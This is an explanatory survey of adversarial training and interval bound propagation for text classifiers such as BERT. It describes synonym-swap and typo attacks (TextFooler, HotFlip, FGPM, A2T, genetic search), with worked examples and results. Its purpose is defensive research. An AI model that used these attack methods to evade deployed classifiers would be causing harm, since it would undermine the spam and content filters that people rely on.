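# Adversarial training and interval bound propagation as defences for text classifiers

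## Text classifiers, word swaps and two kinds of defence

A text classifier assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed list of classes. For example, it might label a film review "positive" or "negative", or an email "spam" or "not spam". Modern classifiers are neural networks trained on labelled examples. They are accurate on ordinary text, but an attacker can often change their answer by replacing a few words with near-synonyms, even though a human reader would still give the original answer.

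Two defences against such word swaps came from image classification. Adversarial training (ADV) searches for damaging swaps during training and teaches the network to classify the altered texts correctly. Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes limits on how much any permitted combination of swaps can change the network's output. If those limits are tight enough, they prove that no permitted combination changes the network's answer.

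### From words to a score

A neural network computes with numbers, so the first step is to replace each word with a list of numbers that represents it, called a word vector or embedding. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) used vectors of 300 numbers in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*. The vectors then pass through layers. A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result and applies a simple function such as ReLU, which changes negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The last layer produces a raw score, called a logit, for each class, and the class with the highest logit is the prediction. When there are only two classes, the network can produce a single score whose sign determines the predicted class.

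Here is a classifier small enough to check by hand. Each word vector has two numbers, z₁ and z₂, and the vector for "good" is (1.0, 0.5). One layer computes h₁ = ReLU(z₁ − z₂) and h₂ = ReLU(z₁ + z₂). The score is s = h₂ − h₁ − 0.4, and the classifier predicts "positive" if s is above 0. For the one-word review "good", h₁ is 0.5 and h₂ is 1.5, so s is 0.6 and the prediction is "positive".

In a real classifier, the weights come from training. A loss function measures how wrong the network is on a labelled example. The usual choice, cross-entropy, turns the logits into probabilities and takes minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class. (A score of 0.6 corresponds to a probability of about 0.65 and a loss of about 0.44.) The training program repeatedly computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves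 the weights a small step the opposite way. An attacker can compute the gradient with respect to the input instead, to find which changes to the input would increase the loss most.

Classifiers differ in how they compute logits from word vectors. A bag-of-words model averages the vectors, ignoring word order, and feeds the average to a small network. A convolutional network (CNN) slides one set of weights along the text, so each output depends on a few neighbouring words. An LSTM (long short-term memory) processes the text word by word and maintains a running state, which learned gates scale up or down. A transformer uses self-attention, which computes for every word a weighted mix of information from all the words in the text, with weights that depend on the words.

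BERT is a transformer that was the standard starting point for text classification for several years. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, trained it in two stages. During pretraining, they picked 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a large body of text, hid most of them and trained the network to recover the originals from the context on both sides. This needs no human labels, so they could use 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia. During fine-tuning, they added one new classification layer and trained all the weights further on labelled examples, which took at most an hour on a single Google Cloud TPU. The smaller version has 12 layers, 768 numbers per token at each layer and 110 million weights; the larger has 24 layers and 340 million weights. The smaller version classified 93.5% of test sentences correctly on SST-2, a sentiment benchmark. BERT's depth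 and self-attention are a serious problem for IBP.

### A swap that flips the answer

A BERT classifier can be accurate on ordinary sentences and still misclassify one when a word is replaced with a near-synonym. In an example from *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland et al., 2020), a BERT sentiment classifier rated "Perfect performance by the actor" 99% positive but "Spotless performance by the actor" 100% negative.

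TextFooler, an attack from *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), found this swap. It identifies the words that matter most to the prediction and replaces them with similar words that fit the grammar, until the label changes. Its targets included BERT, and it reduced the accuracy of almost all of them to below 10% while changing fewer than 20% of the words. An input altered this way is an adversarial example, which NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines as a modified input that stays similar to the original but changes the model's prediction. NIST classifies the technique as an evasion attack, which targets a model after training.

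A word swap counts as a valid attack only if the correct label stays the same. *Breaking BERT* (2025) gives the failed example of replacing "expensive" with "cheap", which may well change the classifier's answer but would also change a person's. Researchers dispute how many published attacks pass this test. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) reports that, against fine-tuned BERT, TextFooler succeeded on 85% of news items and 90% of Yelp reviews, while another attack, BAE, succeeded on 14% and 32%. The same paper then had crowdworkers judge the individual swaps, because a high success rate means little if the swaps distort the text.

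Before defending a classifier, the defender fixes a substitution set for each word, which contains the word itself and the words that may replace it. A text's perturbation set contains every text that permitted substitutions can produce from it. Choosing good substitutes is a separate problem, and the defences take the sets as given.

### Where the defences came from

Both methods began with images, where the attacker's options are easy to describe because each pixel can change by at most a small amount ε. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows why such small changes can cause errors. Suppose a model multiplies each of n pixels by a weight and adds up the results, and the weights have average size m. If the attacker moves every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the output rises by ε·m·n. With 10,000 pixels, an average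 weight size of 0.1 and ε = 0.01, each pixel contributes only 0.001 on average, but the output rises by 10.

Neural networks are close enough to linear for the same trick to work. The fast gradient sign method computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image and moves each pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on a network that classified handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.25, and the network got 89.4% of the altered digits wrong. They then trained a network of the same kind on an equal mix of the loss on clean digits and the loss on altered ones, generating new alterations as the weights changed. The error on altered digits fell to 17.9%. Adversarial training depends on choosing changes that raise the loss. When they instead added or subtracted ε at random for each pixel during training, the error was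 still 86.2%.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim down as a min-max problem. With θ for the network's weights, x for an input, y for its correct label, L for the loss and S for the set of permitted changes η, it reads:

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ max over η in S of L(θ, x + η, y) ]

The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the permitted change that does most harm, and the defender solves the outer minimum by finding weights for which even that change does little. If one could solve the inner problem exactly, a low enough loss on an example would guarantee that no permitted change to it could fool the network. Mądry and colleagues approximated the maximum with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small gradient steps and moves the image back into the permitted set whenever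 a step leaves it. Against the strongest attacks they tried, their best networks kept an accuracy of more than 89% on handwritten digits and 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. For a handful of images they also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points, and it reached much the same loss each time. This is decent evidence that PGD comes close to the worst case, though they acknowledged that it doesn't rule out an isolated point that is much worse.

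PGD can miss inputs that fool a network. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows a handwritten eight that a seemingly robust network still classified as an eight after 200 steps of PGD with 10 random restarts. An exhaustive search within the same limit of ε = 0.1 found a version that the network classified as a two.

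IBP considers a box of images rather than searching for the worst one. The box contains every image whose pixels all lie within ε of their original values. For each number in the next layer, IBP computes a lower and an upper limit that hold for every image in the box, and it repeats this layer by layer up to the logits. If the lower limit for the correct class is above the upper limits for all the others, no image in the box can change the prediction. The method needs about as much computation as running the network twice. It is fast but its limits are loose, because it treats the numbers in a layer as if they varied independently and so allows for combinations that no real image produces.

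Gowal and colleagues showed that a network can adapt during training so that its intervals stay narrow, although earlier work had suggested that the slack made plain intervals too crude to be useful. On handwritten digits at ε = 0.1, they cut the share of test images without a guarantee of a correct answer from 3.67%, the previous best, to 2.23%. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the share fell from 78.22% to a record 67.96%, so about two-thirds of the images still had no guarantee.

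The idea also comes from the analysis of computer programs. Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2018), in *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks*, trained networks with abstract interpretation, which runs a program on whole sets of values instead of single values. The simplest kind of set is a box, and *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks* (2019) notes that the "Box domain" and interval bound propagation are the same.

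### What changes when the input is text

An attacker can change a pixel's brightness slightly, from 0.50 to 0.51, but cannot make such a small change to a word. If the vector for "good" moves from (1.0, 0.5) to (1.01, 0.49), there is no word at the new point. The attacker has to jump to the vector of another word, which may be far away. Gradients can still help to choose that word. *HotFlip* (2017) describes an attack that uses the gradient to estimate which swap of a character or a word would raise the loss most, and it is fast enough to use during training. Jia and colleagues therefore went slightly too far in concluding that adversarial training as practised on images, which relies on following gradients, does not extend to text. However, a gradient describes the effect of very small steps, and a swap is a large one, so the estimate can lead to the wrong word. The attacker also cannot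 spread changes as thinly across a text as across an image, because people notice an altered word or character more readily than an altered pixel, as Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues (2022) observe in *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP*.

The other difficulty is the number of combinations. If each of L words has k permitted choices, counting the word itself, the perturbation set contains k^L texts. Twenty words with nine choices each give about 10^19 texts. For the film reviews in the IMDB dataset, Jia and colleagues counted a median of 10^31 possible versions per review and a maximum of 10^271.

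A budget δ, the largest number of words or characters that may change at once, keeps the count lower without taming it. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, worked with short sentences from film reviews and give the largest perturbation set for any test sentence:

| Budget δ | Synonym swaps | Keyboard typos |
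|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 206 |
| 2 | 674 | 21,116 |
| 3 | 5,136 | 1,436,026 |

Still, these sets are finite, and for short sentences with small budgets a computer can check every member. Researchers can then compare a defence's results with the exact answer, which they can't get by enumeration for a box of pixel values.

### Surviving an attack and having a proof

When Huang and colleagues made that check, they found sentences where an attack had failed even though a successful swap existed. One reviewer praised a film as the sort of romp "that hollywood too rarely provides". HotFlip did not change the classifier's prediction, but trying every possibility showed that replacing "provides" with "gives" changed it from positive to negative. In another review, which said a film "fails loudly in execution", replacing "loudly" with "aloud" changed the prediction to positive. Both are single-word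 swaps, and no sentence in the test set had more than 49 possible swaps of that kind. Huang and colleagues warn that success against an attack may create a "false sense of security".

Any empirical defence, meaning one supported by evidence that attacks failed, has this weakness. The share of texts that a classifier still gets right under attack, its attack accuracy, is an upper bound on its true robust accuracy, since a better attack can only lower the figure. Adversarial training is an empirical defence, and by the count of Goyal and colleagues it accounts for most of the work on defending language models. They divide most of the rest into methods that control changes to the input, such as by detecting or correcting them, and methods that certify robustness. NIST found in 2025 that many defences across machine learning are also used because they appear to work, without a security proof.

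A certified defence proves, for a given input, that no text in the perturbation set changes the prediction. The proof holds against any future attack that uses only the permitted swaps, but a certificate against synonym swaps does not cover typos or paraphrases. IBP can also fail to certify an input that has no harmful swap, when its bounds are too loose. Certified accuracy, the share of texts that a classifier gets right and for which it has a certificate, is therefore a lower bound on true robust accuracy.

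The hand-sized classifier makes the difference concrete. Let the substitution set of "good" contain two more words, "great" and "fine":

| Word | (z₁, z₂) | h₁ | h₂ | Score s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | (1.0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| great | (1.2, 0.3) | 0.9 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| fine | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.8 |

All three scores are above 0, so the classifier is robust to both swaps. An attack that tried only "fine" would raise the score and reveal no problem, although "great" removes two thirds of the margin. Checking every version shows for certain whether the classifier is robust. This is easy with three one-word texts, but a review of thirty words with three choices for each has about 200 trillion versions.

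## Choosing which word changes the classifier must withstand

The list of permitted word changes determines which texts adversarial training can use and which texts a certificate covers, so a robust accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing the list.

Jia and colleagues write the list down as follows. Let a text x consist of the words x₁, …, x_L, and let S(x, i) be the substitution set at position i. The perturbation set is then

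B(x) = { x̃ : x̃ᵢ is in S(x, i) for every i from 1 to L }

where x̃ is an altered text with the same number of words. The choice at one position does not affect the choices at the others. A classifier is robust at x if it gives every text in B(x) the correct label. If there is a budget δ, only the texts that differ from x in at most δ positions count.

Ideally S(x, i) would contain exactly the words that leave the correct label unchanged. People can't check every word in every text, so researchers generate the sets automatically, in one of two standard ways.

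### Neighbours in counter-fitted vectors

The words whose vectors lie closest to a given word's vector are an obvious source of substitutes. These neighbours tend to have similar meanings, but they can also include antonyms, because standard vectors are based on the contexts in which words appear, and antonyms appear in similar contexts. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues, 2016) reports that in GloVe, a widely used set of vectors, the five nearest neighbours of "expensive" included "cheaper" and "inexpensive", and the nearest neighbour of "east" was "west".

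Their remedy, counter-fitting, adjusts finished vectors with the help of known synonyms and antonyms. Let d be the distance between two words before the adjustment and d′ the distance after it, each measured as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the vectors. The procedure minimises the sum of three penalties:

- max(0, 1 − d′) for every antonym pair, which pushes antonyms apart until their vectors are at right angles;
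- d′ for every synonym pair, which pulls synonyms together;
- max(0, d′ − d) for every pair of words that started out close, which discourages the procedure from separating old neighbours without a reason.

Mrkšić and colleagues used 12,802 antonym pairs and 31,828 synonym pairs. A run took less than two minutes on a laptop. Afterwards, the nearest neighbours of "expensive" were "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford". The antonyms were gone, but "afford" is not a synonym, and the new neighbours of "British" included "London" and "BBC".

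In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) used these vectors to build an attack that replaces words. The candidate replacements for a word are its eight nearest neighbours within a distance of 0.5. The attack then discards candidates that do not fit the context, using a language model, which estimates how probable a stretch of text is. On film reviews, the attack was allowed to change at most 20% of the words.

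Jia and colleagues kept the eight neighbours and a distance limit but dropped the 20% cap, so every word that has a neighbour may change at once. They also turned the language-model check into a fixed rule. A neighbour w may replace xᵢ if

log P(xᵢ₋₆ … w … xᵢ₊₆) ≥ log P(xᵢ₋₆ … xᵢ … xᵢ₊₆) − 5

The swap may make the surrounding text at most about 150 times less probable (e⁵ ≈ 148). Alzantot and colleagues had a slower language model, so they could check only one word on either side.

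Jia and colleagues apply this filter only at test time. During training, the classifier must withstand all the neighbours, including those the filter would reject. The training sets therefore contain everything in the test sets, and the classifier can't specialise in the word changes that one language model accepts.

### Fixing the sets before any word changes

The attack of Alzantot and colleagues changes one word at a time and looks up neighbours in the already modified text. It can therefore replace the same word repeatedly and drift away from the original meaning in small steps. Jia and colleagues linked each word to its neighbours, those neighbours to theirs, and so on, and found that 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary fell into a single group, which contained "good", "excellent", "bad" and "terrible". They therefore determine S(x, i) once, from the original text, and forbid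 a second substitution at the same position.

A second reason to fix the substitution sets in advance is that if the language model scores each candidate against the current text, changing one word can permit or forbid a change elsewhere. The choices at each position are then no longer independent, so it is hard to determine which texts belong to the perturbation set, let alone prove anything about all of them. Fixed sets also save computation, because the language model scores each candidate only once.

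The lists also leave 24,389 words, nearly half of the same vocabulary, with no neighbour within the limit, so an attacker can't change them. A classifier can therefore appear robust by basing its answer on these words, without handling synonyms any better. To prevent this for words outside the vocabulary, which also have no substitutes, Jia and colleagues deleted them from the IMDB reviews before passing the reviews to the classifier. They kept the words inside the vocabulary that lack neighbours, so some of the incentive to rely on unchangeable words presumably remained.

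### Synonym databases, typos and a budget

Huang and colleagues took their synonyms from PPDB, a large database of paraphrases, and kept only those that matched in part of speech. For classifiers that read text letter by letter, they allowed typos instead. Each character had one permitted replacement, a neighbouring key on an American keyboard. In both cases they trained with a budget of δ = 3.

The effect of a budget is easy to work out for one of their test sentences, "you've seen them a million times". It has 26 letters with one possible typo each, which gives

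- 26 versions with one typo,
- 26 × 25 / 2 = 325 versions with two,
- 26 × 25 × 24 / 6 = 2,600 versions with three.

That makes 2,951 altered sentences, few enough for Huang and colleagues to try them all. They found that replacing "seen" with "sern" changed the prediction from negative to positive. Without a limit on the number of changed letters, each letter could be right or wrong independently of the others, giving 2²⁶ versions, about 67 million.

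The same sum gives the largest set of typos in the SST film-review data, 1,436,026 texts at δ = 3. A sentence with 205 changeable characters has 205 versions with one typo, 20,910 with two and 1,414,910 with three, and the total also includes the unchanged sentence. Synonym sets are much smaller at the same budget, because a sentence allows far fewer swaps. Jia and colleagues set no budget, and their median of 10³¹ versions per IMDB review is roughly equivalent to 33 words with nine choices each. Their largest set is equivalent to about 284 such words.

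Researchers can also combine the two approaches. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) uses synonym lists checked by a language model and allows up to six replacements per sentence. With the same lists, a certificate against unlimited replacements also holds for any limit, because it covers every text the limit allows. A certificate with a limit guarantees less, but it may be more realistic, since readers may well notice a text in which every third word is slightly off.

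### Whether the swaps keep the label

Requiring a classifier to withstand a word swap assumes that the swap leaves the correct label unchanged. Some of the altered reviews that Jia and colleagues print raise doubts about this. In one, "badly written, and rarely funny" became "desperately written, and rarely hilarious", which is strange English but still negative, and in a positive review "did" became "am". Elsewhere, "worst" became "toughest" and "bad" became "wicked", which some readers would take as praise.

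The attacks' designers reported good results from their own checks. Alzantot and colleagues showed 100 altered reviews to 20 volunteers, and 92.3% of the answers matched the original label. They gave no figure for unaltered reviews, so it is unclear how many of the mismatches came from the swaps. For TextFooler, *Is BERT Really Robust?* reports an average similarity of 0.91 between original and altered film reviews, on a scale from 0 ("dissimilar") to 1 ("similar").

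In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) objected to asking people whether two sentences are similar, because people may say yes when only a few words differ, even if those words change the meaning. They instead asked people to rate whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and proposed 4 as the pass mark. TextFooler scored 3.28 and the attack by Alzantot and colleagues scored 2.70. In one failure, TextFooler turned a "riveting" film into a "baffling" one and its "romantic ride" into a "sappy motorbike".

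Tightening TextFooler's similarity limits until its average scores reached about 4, and adding a grammar checker, cut the attack's success rate against BERT from 85.0% to 13.9% on IMDB and from 93.2% to 5.3% on Yelp reviews. Most of the drop came from the stricter limit on the distance between word vectors. Without that limit, success on IMDB rose back to 87.1%. The choice of which word changes to allow can therefore make the same classifier look fragile or fairly robust. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* is harsher, concluding that between 96% and 99% of the attacks it analysed, from four methods, did not preserve the meaning.

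Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, tested whether counter-fitted neighbours are synonyms. They took words that TextFooler had replaced in news items and compared the 30 nearest neighbours of each with WordNet, a database that lists synonyms separately for each sense of a word. On average, only 0.22 of the 30 were synonyms in the sense that the text required. Another 1.01 were synonyms in a different sense, 1.55 were other forms of the same word, and about 27 were none of these. Dictionaries can also supply synonyms in the wrong sense. WordNet lists both "commend" and "urge" under "recommend", but only "commend" is an acceptable substitute in "I highly recommend it". A part-of-speech filter would accept both because both are verbs.

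These figures weaken the claim that the swaps are synonyms, but they overstate the problem for a defence. Jia and colleagues use 8 neighbours rather than 30 and impose a distance limit. More importantly, a swap can distort a sentence without changing its label. Replacing "film" with "cinema" often makes a sentence read badly, but it doesn't turn a negative review into a positive one.

In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) tested the label directly. They showed 378 people a mix of original reviews and reviews altered by nine attacks, and asked whether each review was positive or negative. The table gives the results for six of the attacks. FGA is Jia and colleagues' faster version of the attack by Alzantot and colleagues.

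| Attack | Source of the substitutes | Readers' label matches the original (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (unaltered reviews) | – | 88.8 |
| TextFooler | counter-fitted neighbours | 85.9 |
| FGA | counter-fitted neighbours | 84.2 |
| PWWS | WordNet | 74.8 |
| BERT-Attack | BERT's guesses | 71.1 |
| BAE | BERT's guesses | 55.4 |
| CLARE | a masked language model's guesses | 55.4 |

With two classes, 55.4% is barely above the 50% expected from guessing. A model like BERT is a poor source of synonyms because it predicts words that fit the gap, and "good" and "bad" fit most gaps equally well. Counter-fitted neighbours do much better. FGA's shortfall against the unaltered reviews was not statistically significant, but with roughly 210 judgements per attack, the study could easily have missed a drop of a few points.

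This is decent support for the lists of Jia and colleagues, at least for sentiment, but it covers less than their certificates do. The FGA texts and those that Alzantot and colleagues showed to volunteers had at most 20% of their words changed, and the texts in the 2023 study were no longer than 50 words. Jia and colleagues certify long reviews in which every word with a neighbour may change. Dyrmishi and colleagues found no link between the number of changed words and how often readers kept the label, which is mildly encouraging. But *Double Perturbation* (2021) found that even one synonym substitution can change how readers judge sentiment. Annotators gave the same sentiment before and after the substitution for 85% of original texts, but for only 71% of texts already altered to make the classifier vulnerable.

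If the list of allowed substitutions is too broad, measured robust accuracy will be too low, because the evaluation penalises the classifier for changing its answer even when the correct answer has changed. Training on such a list also teaches the classifier to ignore differences between words that matter to readers, which is likely to reduce its accuracy on ordinary text.

### Changes outside the list

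A list can also be too short. A certificate covers a swap only if the substitute is on the list, and attackers can use words that aren't. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), people who altered texts by hand, without access to the model's weights, changed the classifier's answer in about half the cases. They needed 10.9 queries on average, whereas some automated attacks need thousands.

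The definition of B(x) also excludes whole types of change. Morris, Lifland and colleagues describe attacks that insert or remove important words, and others that paraphrase the entire sentence, for instance with a translation system. Most of these fall outside B(x) because x̃ must have as many words as x, and each word must come from the set for its position. If an attacker adds "frankly" at the beginning, every later word shifts by one position and no longer lines up with its set. Jia and colleagues left insertions and deletions to future work. Huang and colleagues placed paraphrases outside their specification, though they thought the specification might be extended to text added before or after the original.

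## Adversarial training with discrete words

Adversarial training on text has the same aim as on images, except that the attacker picks a text from the perturbation set B(x) instead of shifting pixels:

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ max over x̃ in B(x) of L(θ, x̃, y) ]

As on images, researchers usually train on the original input as well, and Huang and colleagues gave the two losses equal weight.

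PGD can't do the inner search directly, because its steps land between words. Rounding to the nearest word doesn't always identify a single word. In the small classifier from the start, the loss on "good" rises fastest when z₂ falls, and a step of 0.2 in that direction leads to (1.0, 0.3), which is 0.2 from both "good" and "great".

There are three ways around this obstacle. The first uses the gradient only to choose among real words. The second lets each word vector move freely within a small ball, even though the result is not a word. The third is a compromise that restricts the movement to the region between a word and its permitted substitutes.

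### Choosing among real words

HotFlip needs only one gradient to score every possible swap. Let e(w) be the vector of the current word, e(w′) the vector of a candidate, and g the gradient of the loss with respect to the current word's vector. The score is

estimated change in loss = (e(w′) − e(w)) · g

where the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. The estimate would be exact if the loss changed at a constant rate all the way from one word to the other.

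For "good", both ReLUs in the small classifier pass their input on unchanged, so the score simplifies to s = (z₁ + z₂) − (z₁ − z₂) − 0.4 = 2z₂ − 0.4. The correct label is "positive", so the loss is log(1 + e⁻ˢ). At s = 0.6, the score for "good", the loss is 0.44 and changes by −0.354 per unit of s. Since s changes by 2 per unit of z₂ and doesn't depend on z₁, the gradient g is about (0, −0.71).

| Swap | e(w′) − e(w) | HotFlip's score | Predicted loss | True loss |
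|---|---|---|---|---|
| good → great | (0.2, −0.2) | +0.14 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| good → fine | (−0.2, 0.1) | −0.07 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

HotFlip picks "great", which is indeed the worst permitted word, and adversarial training would then adjust the weights to lower the loss on "great".

The estimate can be badly wrong when a swap takes the network past the bend in a ReLU. Suppose the list also contained "decent", with the vector (−0.3, 0.6). HotFlip would give it −0.07, the same as "fine", because z₂ rises by 0.1 in both cases. But z₁ − z₂ is now negative, so h₁ is 0, h₂ is 0.3 and the true score is −0.1. This swap would change the prediction to "negative". HotFlip would choose "great" instead, so the classifier would not train on the text it misclassifies.

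HotFlip is attractive because it needs little computation. Measuring the effect of every swap in a 200-word review, with eight candidates per word, would take 1,600 runs of the classifier. HotFlip estimates these effects with one forward and one backward pass. To change several symbols, it can make the best swap, recompute the gradient and repeat, or it can use a beam search, which keeps the b most promising altered texts at each stage instead of one. A beam search for r changes takes about b × r passes in each direction.

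*HotFlip* tested this mainly on a classifier that reads AG News, a set of news items in four categories, letter by letter. Even a beam search was too slow for training, so the training version computed the gradient once per text and changed 20% of the characters in one go. The full beam search then attacked each finished classifier:

| Training | Error on clean text (%) | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|
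| Ordinary | 8.27 | 98.16 |
| On changes found without gradients | 8.60 | 95.63 |
| On noise added to character vectors | 8.03 | 87.43 |
| On HotFlip's changes | 7.65 | 69.32 |

Training on real altered texts helped most and even reduced the error on clean text. The attack still succeeded more than two-thirds of the time, which the paper attributes to using a quick search in training but a thorough one at test time.

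A weak search in training can also produce a classifier that looks much safer than it is. Huang and colleagues trained a letter-by-letter film-review classifier on typos chosen by HotFlip, up to three per sentence. Its accuracy was 74.9% when HotFlip attacked it, but only 25.8% when they tried every permitted combination of typos. For synonyms, the two figures were 76.8% and 74.6%. A sentence has far more typo variants than synonym variants, so a quick search is more likely to miss the worst one.

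### What a stronger search costs

An attacker with more time can measure the effect of swaps instead of estimating it. TextFooler does this greedily, and finds the most important words by deleting each one in turn and measuring how much the classifier's confidence drops. The attack by Alzantot and colleagues uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly changes and combines texts in a population of altered texts. Jia and colleagues ran it with a population of 60 texts for 40 rounds.

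Their genetic attack took more than three hours to run on 1,000 IMDB reviews against a small CNN. At that speed, one pass through 20,000 training reviews would take more than 60 hours, and training needs many passes. This is why Jia and colleagues left adversarial training out of their comparison as "prohibitively slow" and used random substitutions as their baseline. The genetic attack is too slow for training, but adversarial training does not need the strongest available attack at every step.

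Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training with Fast Gradient Projection Method against Synonym Substitution based Text Attacks*, built a cheaper search on the same score as HotFlip's. Their method, FGPM, works as follows:

1. Fix the synonyms for each word of the original text, using counter-fitted vectors.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss once.
3. Find the highest-scoring synonym at each position, and make the single swap with the highest score overall.
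4. Repeat from step 2 until the prediction changes. The attack counts as successful only if it has replaced less than 25% of the words.

The next table shows how long four attacks took on 200 AG News items and an undefended LSTM's accuracy under each one. The improved genetic attack is a variant that can replace the word at the same position more than once.

| Attack | Time (seconds) | Remaining accuracy (%) |
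|---|---|---|
| FGPM | 29 | 31.0 |
| Greedy synonym search | 643 | 35.0 |
| PWWS | 28,203 | 30.0 |
| Improved genetic attack | 47,142 | 26.5 |

FGPM is a few points weaker but about 1,600 times faster than the genetic attack, which is fast enough to generate new examples from the current weights throughout training. Training on these examples raised the LSTM's accuracy under the genetic attack from 26.5% to 83.0%. Wang and colleagues then added a penalty on the distance between the logits for the original and the altered text, which raised accuracy under the attack to 88.0%. Accuracy on the full clean test set fell only slightly, from 92.6% to 92.0%.

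These gains are large, but they were measured on only 200 test items and with a limited set of attacks. Four of the five attacks left the LSTM with exactly 88.0% accuracy. That could mean that hardly any synonym still affects the classifier, or that all four searches failed in similar ways. Finding out which would require an exhaustive check or a certificate. Methods developed for images also don't reliably work on text. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training for images, left the same LSTM with 24.0% accuracy under the genetic attack, slightly worse than no defence.

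### Making the search affordable for BERT

Large transformers take more computation to run, so Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, reduced both the computation needed for each attack and the number of attacks. Their attack, A2T, resembles TextFooler but ranks words by the size of the loss gradient at each word's vector, which takes one forward and one backward pass instead of one forward pass per word. To check that the altered text is similar to the original, A2T uses DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT that needs a tenth of the memory of TextFooler's checker.

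TextFooler took 17,268 seconds to attack 1,000 IMDB reviews. Ranking words by gradient reduced this to 8,760 seconds, and the smaller checker to 5,988. That is still six seconds per review, or 33 hours for a training set of 20,000. Yoo and Qi therefore generated new examples only once per epoch (one pass through the training data), and only enough to equal 20% of the training set. This takes at least 4,000 attacks, or nearly seven hours, per epoch. They trained BERT for one epoch on clean text and three with the added examples. Raising the share above 20% did not make the classifier more robust.

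The table gives the success rates of five attacks on BERT before and after this training. IMDB has long film reviews, while Rotten Tomatoes has short ones. The PSO attack searches with a swarm of candidate texts and takes its substitute words from HowNet, a different dictionary.

| Attack | IMDB, before (%) | IMDB, after (%) | Rotten Tomatoes, before (%) | Rotten Tomatoes, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
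| A2T | 42.9 | 12.7 | 20.9 | 13.2 |
| TextFooler | 85.0 | 66.0 | 91.6 | 90.6 |
| BAE | 60.5 | 46.7 | 52.6 | 51.5 |
| PWWS | 87.5 | 70.9 | 82.1 | 80.4 |
| PSO | 43.8 | 16.5 | 81.6 | 73.2 |

Adversarial training with A2T also protected BERT against attacks not used in training, but unevenly. On IMDB it reduced every attack's success rate by about a fifth or more, while on the short reviews TextFooler still succeeded nine times out of ten. A2T has strict rules about which swaps preserve meaning, so looser attacks can use substitutes that never appeared in training. Some of those substitutes probably change the correct label too, and then the classifier is right to change its prediction.

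Yoo and Qi also tested the defended BERT on 1,000 IMDB reviews that TextFooler had altered to fool the undefended one. The defended model classified 94% of them correctly, but when TextFooler attacked it directly, 66% of the attacks succeeded. Accuracy on old adversarial examples is poor evidence of robustness, because an attacker can search for new ones that fool the defended model.

The source of the substitutes also affects clean accuracy. With counter-fitted neighbours, adversarial training raised BERT's clean accuracy on IMDB from 94.0% to 94.5%. When Yoo and Qi used BERT's guesses as substitutes instead, it fell from 94.0% to 93.1%. On SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, it fell from 90.3% to 87.9%. Yoo and Qi suspect that many of BERT's guesses changed the meaning, so the training set contained texts with the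 wrong label. Dyrmishi and colleagues likewise found that human readers often no longer give a text its original label after such swaps.

### Fresh examples, old examples and random ones

In many earlier papers on text, researchers used a simpler procedure. They trained a classifier, attacked it once, added the altered texts to the training set and trained a new classifier from scratch. Ivgi and Berant (2021), in *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training*, call this offline augmentation. Its weakness is that the added texts exploit the faults of the old classifier, and the procedure does not search for faults in the new one. In their online version, half of every training batch consists of texts that an attack has just found against the current weights. This approximates the min-max problem more closely, and it made classifiers substantially more robust than offline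 augmentation did on all three of their datasets, two of film reviews and one of yes/no questions about Wikipedia paragraphs.

They also improved the search. A greedy search keeps only the best swap at each stage, so it can miss a successful attack that starts with a worse swap. Suppose one swap lowers the probability of the correct class to 0.60 and another lowers it to 0.65, but only the second can lead to a text below 0.5. A greedy search takes the first and fails. Best-first search keeps all the texts it has tried in a queue, ordered by that probability, and returns to an earlier one when further swaps don't lower the probability enough.

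To reduce the number of classifier runs, Ivgi and Berant first hide each word in turn to find the most sensitive position, then try synonyms only at that position. With 100 replaceable words and eight synonyms each, this takes about 108 runs per stage instead of 800. They limited the search to 1,000 runs per text, which is still a lot of computation when every training step needs new examples.

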